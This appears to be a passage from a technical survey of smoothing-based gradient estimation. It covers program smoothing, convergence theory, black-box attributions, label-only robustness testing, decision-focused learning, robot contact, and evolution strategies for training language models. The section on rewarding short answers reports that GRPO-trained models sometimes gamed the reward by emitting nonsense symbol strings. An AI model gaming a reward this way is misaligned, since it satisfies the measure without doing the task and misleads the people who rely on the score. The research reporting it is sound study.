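If we can see the program's code, we can smooth each condition separately. In *Diagonalisation SGD*, Wagner, Khajwal and Ong (2024) replace every if-condition with a sigmoid of width η, so automatic differentiation gives unbiased gradient estimates for the smoothed program. The sigmoid's steepest slope is 1/(4η), so a smaller η approximates the original program more closely but makes the gradients noisier. They therefore reduce η at every step and prove convergence for the original objective if the step sizes γ_k sum to infinity while the sum of γ_k²V_k stays finite, where V_k bounds the variance at step k. For example, steps of 1/k are small enough if the variance grows like √k. The method still samples the program's own random variables, and the proof needs that randomness to make the original objective smooth already, so it does not cover a fixed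 rule with no randomness.

Smooth interpretation, which Chaudhuri and Solar-Lezama proposed in 2010, avoids sampling. It replaces each input with a Gaussian distribution and passes means and variances through the program. At an if-statement, it follows both branches and weights each by its probability. For the lending applicant, the product of the two conditions' weights is the exact h_σ of 0.276. Each weight is a smooth formula in the inputs, so Kreikemeyer and Andelfinger can apply automatic differentiation to the whole calculation.

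Smooth interpretation is exact here because the two conditions use independent inputs. But after a branch, it keeps the variable's old distribution, including values that the condition has ruled out. It therefore gives the earlier impossible rule, which requires an income of at least 50 and at most 46, a pass probability of 0.095 instead of zero. Multiplying separately smoothed conditions produces the same error.

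*DeGAS* (Randone, Doz and colleagues, 2026) corrects most of this error by cutting off the excluded part of the distribution and fitting a new Gaussian to the mean and variance of what remains. Incomes of at least 50 have a mean of 52.6 and a standard deviation of 2.1, and a Gaussian with these values falls below 46 only 0.08% of the time. The pass probability becomes about 0.0002. On thirteen test programs, DeGAS was about as accurate and fast as standard sampling methods, and it solved some problems on which they failed to converge. It accepts only programs without loops.

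Long programs are harder because the number of paths can double at every if-statement. Smooth interpretation limits this number by merging similar paths. But if a variable equals 0 on one path and 1 on the other, the merged path represents it as a Gaussian centred on ½. A tiny change in the input can also change which paths merge. Kreikemeyer and Andelfinger found that this makes the gradient jump and sometimes gives it the wrong sign. They propose sampling whole runs of the program instead, and combining automatic differentiation along each path with an estimate of how the path probabilities change. This method was competitive on all four of their test problems and converged fastest on the one with the most parameters.

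### Convergence theory and its continuity assumption

Most theory of smoothing for optimisation assumes that the objective is L-Lipschitz, meaning that its steepness is at most L. Averaging over a ball of radius r then changes the function by at most Lr, so a good solution of the smoothed problem is nearly as good for the original. A binary-valued rule h is not Lipschitz, and on a flat boundary its smoothed value differs from h by ½ however little noise we use.

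Much of this work looks for a Goldstein stationary point, a point where some weighted average of the gradients within a distance r has length at most e. Xia, Lin and Deng (2025), in *Revisiting Randomized Smoothing*, replace the single limit L with one that can vary from place to place, and find such a point in a number of evaluations that grows as d^(3/2)/(re³), up to logarithmic factors. Their functions can have corners but not jumps, which rules out binary-valued rules. The target would be meaningless for those rules, because their gradient is zero wherever it exists and any point on a plateau would qualify.

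Other recent results have similar restrictions. Paul and Bhatnagar (2025), in *Zeroth-Order Non-smooth Non-convex Optimization via Gaussian Smoothing*, again assume Lipschitz functions and prove convergence to a region around the stationary points whose size depends on σ. *A Gaussian smoothing-based zeroth-order method for Goldstein second-order stationarity* (2026) requires the gradient itself to be Lipschitz.

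Random 0-or-1 outputs are easier to handle than a fixed 0-or-1 rule. The method in *Stochastic Non-Smooth Non-Convex Optimization with Decision-Dependent Distributions* (Liu, Wan and colleagues, 2026) requires only the average output to be Lipschitz. For example, it applies when a customer either buys or doesn't, but the probability of a sale changes gradually with the price. The number of evaluations grows as d²/(r³e³).

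*Convergence of a class of gradient-free optimisation schemes* (Andrieu, Chopin and colleagues, 2025) allows jumps of limited size in the objective itself. Its method follows the gradient of the Gaussian-smoothed objective while reducing both the step size and σ. If outputs are bounded and the size of step n is proportional to 1/n, the smoothed gradient tends to zero when σ falls as a power of n, more slowly than n^(−1/4). At that limiting rate, halving σ takes 16 times as many steps.

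Relating this to the original problem also requires the objective to take the lower value at each jump. To maximise h, an optimiser can minimise 1 − h, which meets this condition if inputs exactly on the boundary pass, as in "income at least 50". Each local minimum of the original objective is then the limit of points where the smoothed gradient tends to zero, so if the optimiser converges, its limit is a candidate minimum.

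This guarantee is weak for a binary-valued rule, because the smoothed gradient φ(t/σ)/σ also tends to zero as σ shrinks at any failing input away from the boundary. An optimiser that reduces σ before it gets close to the boundary can therefore stop at a failing input and still satisfy the theorem.

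## Where smoothed gradients are used

The score-function estimator needs only a system's outputs, so it works even if the system's internals are secret or its steps are discrete. Researchers add noise to whatever they want to understand or adjust, such as the pixels of an image, the costs given to a route planner, the movements of a robot or the parameters of a language model.

### Explaining a decision without seeing inside the model

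An attribution method scores each input by how much it contributed to a decision. Many such methods use gradients, but companies that sell access to a model usually release only its outputs, and a hard rule has no informative gradient. *On Gradient-like Explanation under a Black-box Setting* (Cai and Wunder, 2024) estimates the gradient by adding Gaussian noise to the input.

Even an exact gradient can be a poor explanation. An applicant with an income of 100 and a debt of 15 passes the lending rule comfortably, but the smoothed rule is flat there, so the income derivative is practically zero. Integrated gradients, a standard method for models with accessible gradients, deals with this by comparing the input x with a baseline b that stands for missing information, such as a black image:

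attribution of input i = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × (average of ∂F/∂xᵢ along the straight line from b to x).

The attributions add up to F(x) − F(b), a property called completeness.

Cai and Wunder's method, GEEX, puts estimated gradients into this formula. Each query uses a new random point on the line and new noise, so 5,000 queries cover the line densely. Each query returns the model's confidence in a class, which is more informative than a label.

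To compare explanations, Cai and Wunder deleted pixels in order of attribution and measured how much the original network's confidence fell. A score near 1 means the confidence collapsed after only a few deletions. On ImageNet, they replaced deleted pixels with either a blurred version of the image or random values.

| Method | Needs gradients | Digits | ImageNet, blurred | ImageNet, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
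| Integrated gradients | yes | 0.943 | 0.881 | 0.916 |
| SmoothGrad | yes | 0.884 | 0.378 | 0.856 |
| GEEX | no | 0.947 | 0.795 | 0.906 |
| RISE | no | 0.910 | 0.766 | 0.870 |
| LIME | no | 0.865 | 0.693 | 0.884 |
| Estimated gradient alone | no | 0.883 | 0.381 | 0.729 |
| Random order | no | 0.309 | 0.400 | 0.743 |

RISE and LIME hide parts of the image and measure how the output changes. GEEX did better than both in every test, and slightly better than integrated gradients on digits.

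On ImageNet, the estimated gradient alone did worse than deleting pixels in random order. SmoothGrad helps to separate the causes because it averages exact gradients over noise, so it has the same target without the estimation error. When deleted pixels were replaced with blurred values, SmoothGrad also did worse than random order, so the problem there is using a gradient without a baseline. With random replacements, SmoothGrad did much better than random order but the estimated gradient did not, which suggests that estimation error was the problem. Because the network has 268,203 input values, it would take about 421,000 samples just to make the error as small as the gradient for a 0-or-1 output at a flat boundary.

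GEEX reduces this error on ImageNet by blurring each noise vector so that neighbouring pixels change together. This makes small patterns easier to detect, but the noise is no longer independent between pixels, so the estimate mixes the derivatives of neighbouring pixels.

### The rule or its smoothed version?

At a fixed noise level, the estimates converge to the gradient of the smoothed function F_σ, so the attributions add up to F_σ(x) − F_σ(b). Cai and Wunder state completeness for F, meaning that the attributions add up to F(x) − F(b). This holds only if the two differences are equal, as they are when F is linear.

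The lending rule shows how far the two can differ. Suppose we explain why an applicant with income 48 and debt 15 was rejected, using an approved applicant with income 60 and debt 10 as the baseline. Debt stays below its limit of 20 along the line between them, so the fall from 1 to 0 is entirely due to income. With σ = 4, income gets −0.648 and debt gets −0.064, which add up to −0.712, the change in h_σ from 0.988 to 0.276. Debt therefore gets about 9% of the total, although it played no part in the decision.

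With σ = 1, income gets −0.977 and debt gets almost nothing. With a smaller σ, the estimate matches the rule more closely but is noisier. For the image networks, the deletion test is somewhat reassuring, because it measures the original network's confidence and GEEX still scored well.

*Forward Learning for Gradient-based Black-box Saliency Map Generation* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2024) uses the fact that this estimate matches SmoothGrad's average for a differentiable network. Someone who can only query the network can therefore reproduce a SmoothGrad map, given enough queries. To reduce the variance, the paper's method adds noise to one randomly placed rectangle at a time instead of the whole image. The proof compares the two approaches at an equal number of noisy copies per pixel. If a rectangle covers each pixel with probability q, the rectangle method needs 1/q times as many queries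 to reach that number, which cancels the gain for a nearly linear network whose gradient is spread evenly over the image.

They also applied the method to GPT-Vision, a model that answers questions about images in text. They describe what to differentiate as an open problem when a model returns only a label or text. One of their proposals is to measure how much the meaning of the answer changes.

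### Testing robustness with labels alone

A defence can defeat gradient-based attacks without making a classifier robust. For example, rounding the input before classifying it makes the gradient zero almost everywhere. The adversarial perturbations still exist, but a tester has to find them another way.

A tester who sees only a model's labels can estimate a smoothed gradient from the labels of noisy copies of an input, but the estimate is nearly useless far from a decision boundary. *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack* (Cheng, Le and colleagues, 2018) avoids this problem by smoothing the distance to the boundary in a given direction instead of the label. The tester can measure this distance using only labels, and it usually varies gradually as the direction changes. Estimated gradients of the distance can then guide the search towards directions in which the boundary is closer.

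The table gives the average ℓ2 length of the perturbations that Cheng and colleagues found and of those from a standard attack that has full access to the network.

| Images | Labels only | Queries per image | Full access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1.01 | 126,486 | 0.99 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.145 | 133,662 | 0.101 |
| ImageNet | 3.11 | 237,342 | 1.94 |

Within 30,000 queries, the method also found hard-to-see perturbations for gradient-boosted decision trees, which have no usable gradient. A defence that only hides a neural network's gradient therefore gives no real protection, and a failed gradient attack is not evidence of robustness.

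A label-only test that fails to find a small adversarial perturbation is also weak evidence of robustness, because the result depends on the number of queries. On ImageNet, the average perturbation was 6.98 after 71,100 queries and 4.71 after 127,086, so a tester who stopped at the lower count would have overestimated the network's robustness.

### Learning through an optimiser

Many systems predict costs and pass them to an optimiser, such as a route planner, which returns the option with the lowest predicted cost. Decision-focused learning trains the prediction model on the quality of the resulting decisions rather than the accuracy of its predictions. This is difficult because a small change in the predicted costs usually leaves the decision unchanged, while a slightly larger one can switch it abruptly. The gradient of the final cost with respect to the predictions is therefore zero almost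 everywhere.

Suppose a model predicts 20 minutes for route A and 23 for route B, but the true averages are 25 and 22. The planner picks A, and raising A's prediction to 21 doesn't change that choice. Now add independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 3 minutes to both predictions. The planner picks A with probability Φ(3/(3√2)) ≈ 0.76, and the expected travel time is 24.3 minutes. Raising A's prediction now reduces the expected time at a rate of about 0.22 minutes per minute, so gradient descent moves the prediction up towards the true average.

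A perturbed optimiser (Berthet and colleagues, 2020) is an optimiser averaged over noise in its costs. *Decision-Focused On-Policy Learning for Contextual Linear Optimization with Partial Feedback* (Benslimane, Ye and colleagues, 2026) uses one for repeated decisions where the learner sees only the result of its own choice. A driver, for example, finds out how long the chosen route took but not how long the alternatives would have taken. In each round, the method draws a random cost prediction, makes the best decision for that prediction, and observes the actual cost y. The score-function estimator then estimates the gradient from y alone.

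Here the smoothed objective is exact, because the system actually makes the randomised decisions. The noise also makes the driver sometimes try other routes, which provides information about them.

The estimate is noisy because it does not use the structure of the problem. Benslimane and colleagues therefore combine it with a second gradient estimate. They fit a separate model to the observed feedback to predict the average costs, then compute the gradient as if these predictions were correct. This estimate is biased at first but improves as data accumulate. Its guarantee assumes that the cost model can represent the true averages and that the decisions cover enough options to identify them.

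The average squared length of the gradient provably falls at least as fast as 1/√T over T rounds. The method was tested on selecting the best k items, finding shortest paths, pricing products and scheduling energy use. Its average cumulative regret, the total extra cost compared with the best decisions, was lower than that of the standard contextual-bandit methods on all four tasks and lower than that of linear Thompson sampling on three.

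### Robot contact

A robot hand exerts no force on a box until the hand touches the box. Suppose a planned movement stops 1 cm short. A small change to the plan still leaves the box where it is, so the derivative of the box's position with respect to the plan is zero. A planner that follows derivatives therefore gets no indication that moving the hand further would push the box.

Let u be how far the plan would carry the hand past the point of contact, negative if the hand stops short. In a simple model, the box moves by max(0, u). Under Gaussian noise, the average movement has slope Φ(u/σ). With u = −1 cm and σ = 1 cm, the slope is 0.16, so following the gradient makes the planner push further.

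Smoothing also introduces an error. In this example, the box moves 0.08 cm on average even though the hand's planned movement never reaches it. At the exact point of contact, the error is 0.40 cm.

Suh, Pang and Tedrake developed this idea in *Bundled gradients through contact via randomized smoothing* (2022). They replaced the exact derivative at contact with a smoothed estimate, which improved the convergence of trajectory optimisation, according to *Bundled Contact Gradients* (2026). *Augmenting differentiable physics with randomized smoothing* (2022) compared ordinary and smoothed versions of differential dynamic programming, which uses derivatives of the motion to repeatedly improve a sequence of commands. The smoothed version solved a task that required breaking contact at precise moments, but the ordinary version failed because its derivatives were uninformative. The noise must shrink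 during the optimisation for the result to be optimal for the original physics.

Averaging the simulator's own derivatives over noise also works for the simple box model, which has a corner but no jump. It becomes unreliable for stiff contacts, where a large force appears over a tiny distance. *Bundled Contact Gradients* trains a robot controller to follow fast movements and applies smoothing only at the stiff contacts in the simulation.

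### Training a language model on outcomes

When a language model solves an arithmetic puzzle, a program can check the answer but can't identify which token caused a mistake. If the model always picks its most likely next token, a tiny change to its parameters usually leaves the answer unchanged, so the gradient of a pass-or-fail reward is zero almost everywhere.

Evolution strategies smooth the reward over the parameters. They add Gaussian noise to all the model's parameters, score each perturbed model on some questions, and move the original parameters towards those of the perturbed models that scored well. This is the score-function estimator with the parameters as its inputs.

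Policy-gradient methods, the usual choice in reinforcement learning, take the expectation over sampled answers instead. A language model assigns a probability to each possible answer, and these probabilities change smoothly with the parameters, even though each answer either passes or fails. For a reward r, one sample contributes

- r · ε/σ in evolution strategies, where σε is the noise added to the parameters and ε is standard Gaussian;
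- r · ∇log π(answer) in a policy gradient, where π is the probability the model assigns to the answer.

The first term needs only forward runs of the model, while the second needs backpropagation, which takes much more memory.

Sampling answers is a kind of smoothing. If the model's scores for two tokens differ by s, sampling picks the higher-scoring one with probability 1/(1 + e^(−s)), the same sigmoid that results from smoothing a threshold with logistic noise. A policy gradient thus uses a new random choice at every token, whereas an evolution strategy draws noise once for the whole model.

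In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) applied this method to all the parameters of models with up to 8 billion parameters, using only 30 perturbed models per step. They trained the models on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The table compares the resulting accuracy with GRPO's. GRPO is a policy-gradient method that scores each answer relative to other answers to the same question.

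| Model | Before training | GRPO | Evolution strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 0.1% | 0.5% | 14.4% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 31.2% | 52.8% | 66.8% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 0.4% | 13.0% | 16.8% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 8.1% | 51.3% | 61.2% |

Qiu and colleagues tuned GRPO's settings separately for each model but used the same settings for every evolution-strategies run. The smallest model almost never answered correctly, so its sampled answers gave GRPO little to learn from. They suggest that perturbing the parameters produced better models to continue from.

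In a second experiment, Qiu and colleagues rewarded short answers. Models trained with GRPO sometimes produced short strings of nonsense symbols unless a penalty kept them close to the original model. Models trained with the evolution strategy did not, even without a penalty. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a trick that works only at one precise parameter setting scores badly on average when noise is added to the parameters. They consider smoothing a plausible explanation for their results but say direct evidence is still missing.

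Favouring solutions that hold up under noise can also lead away from the best one. *Bridging Spherical Black-Box Optimizers* illustrates this with the Rosenbrock function, (1 − x)² + 100(y − x²)², which has its minimum at (1, 1) in a narrow curved valley. Averaging over Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ moves the minimum to x = 1/(1 + 400σ²), so σ = 0.05 halves x. The paper's hybrid method also gives extra weight to the best samples, which keeps the result closer to the true minimum.

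### How 30 samples can train billions of parameters

Thirty samples can be enough for billions of parameters, although the earlier estimate of πd/2 suggests that far more are needed. Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) explain in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* that most directions in parameter space hardly affect the task, so errors in those directions do little harm. The updates move the parameters slightly forward in the useful directions and randomly in the rest.

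If d is the number of parameters, N the number of perturbed models per step and a the step size, the random walk after T steps has a length of about

a√(dT/N).

Hoy and colleagues trained a model with about 4 billion parameters on four tasks in turn, using N = 30, a = 0.00075 and 100 steps per task. The table compares the measured change in the parameters with this formula. It also gives accuracy on MMLU, a general-knowledge test that was not part of the training. The original model scored 77.5% on MMLU.

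| After training on | Change, evolution strategies | Formula | Change, GRPO | MMLU, evolution strategies | MMLU, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 87.3 | 86.6 | 1.00 | 77.0% | 77.0% |
| Mathematics | 122.8 | 122.5 | 1.15 | 76.2% | 77.5% |
| Chemistry | 150.0 | 150.0 | 1.65 | 74.6% | 78.0% |
| Reading comprehension | 173.0 | 173.2 | 1.84 | 73.8% | 78.3% |

Almost all of the change comes from the random walk. The method rescales the rewards to a standard deviation of 1, so the expected update in one step cannot be longer than a. Over the first 100 steps, the systematic movement is therefore at most 0.075, less than a thousandth of the total.

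The model tolerates this random movement because its noisy copies were already further away than the parameters moved during the first task. With σ = 0.0015, each copy lies about σ√d ≈ 95 from the current model. But the movement accumulates, and the falling MMLU scores suggest that it gradually damages other abilities. However, accuracy on IFEval, a test of following instructions, rose by 2.2 points with evolution strategies, while it fell by 1.3 with GRPO.

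These results also qualify the advantage that Qiu and colleagues reported. When Hoy and colleagues trained on each task separately, 300 steps of evolution strategies beat GRPO on all four, but by only 1.5 to 5.2 percentage points. On Countdown, evolution strategies scored 78.6% and GRPO scored 74.5%. In sequential training, they used 100 steps per task because 300 markedly reduced accuracy on earlier tasks.

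### Larger populations

Qiu and colleagues used few perturbed models partly because each one needs its own noise for every parameter. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) introduces EGGROLL, a method that generates this noise from far fewer random numbers. For each matrix of parameters, EGGROLL draws two random vectors and multiplies each entry of one by each entry of the other to fill a matrix of noise. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix then takes 8,192 random numbers instead of 16.8 million. This lets a graphics card run many perturbed models at once, at up to 91% of the speed of running the unperturbed model.

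Sarkar and colleagues used evolution strategies, with up to 1,048,576 perturbed models per step, to train a small language model from scratch. The model has 8-bit integer weights and calculates only with integers, so ordinary backpropagation does not apply. It reached a test loss of 3.40 bits per byte, compared with 3.58 for a transformer trained by backpropagation with floating-point numbers. This shows that evolution strategies can train a network with no usable gradient, but not that they are better than backpropagation, because the two models also differ in design.

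Sarkar and colleagues also prove that the Gaussian update approaches the ordinary gradient as d grows, provided the function is smooth near the current parameters and σ shrinks faster than 1/√d. This limit doesn't help with a pass-or-fail reward, so the noise has to stay large enough to change some answers, but not much larger. In tests in *EGGROLL, Unrolled* (Kaya and Hashemi, 2026), raising σ from 0.001 to 0.004 cut the average reward by 70 to 100%.

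EGGROLL's noise is not Gaussian, but its update uses the weights for Gaussian noise, so the update does not follow the smoothed gradient exactly. Kaya and Hashemi show that the average update equals the smoothed gradient after a filter that weakens its rapidly varying parts, more in some directions than in others. They construct a function with a maximum that the update moves away from. For quadratic functions the update is exact, and in their tests on a small language model its average direction hardly depended on how closely the noise resembled Gaussian noise. EGGROLL's noise takes less computation than Gaussian noise and adds little variance to the estimate, 0.098% for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix if the reward is locally linear.

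EGGROLL evaluates each noise sample together with its negative. Kaya and Hashemi replaced these pairs with a leave-one-out baseline, which roughly halved the squared error of the gradient estimate for the same number of evaluations. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and MATH-500, a harder set, after equal training time.

| Model and test | Opposite pairs | Leave-one-out |
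|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 8 billion parameters, GSM8K | 65.9% | 80.0% |
| Qwen3, 14 billion, GSM8K | 71.2% | 79.1% |
| Qwen3, 14 billion, MATH-500 | 44.7% | 52.8% |

The gains come mainly from taking more steps rather than more accurate ones. On MATH-500, the 14-billion-parameter model received about 523 updates with leave-one-out in the time it took to make 200 with pairs. When Kaya and Hashemi kept the number of updates the same and used the saved evaluations for more noise vectors, the squared error fell by about half, but accuracy hardly changed.
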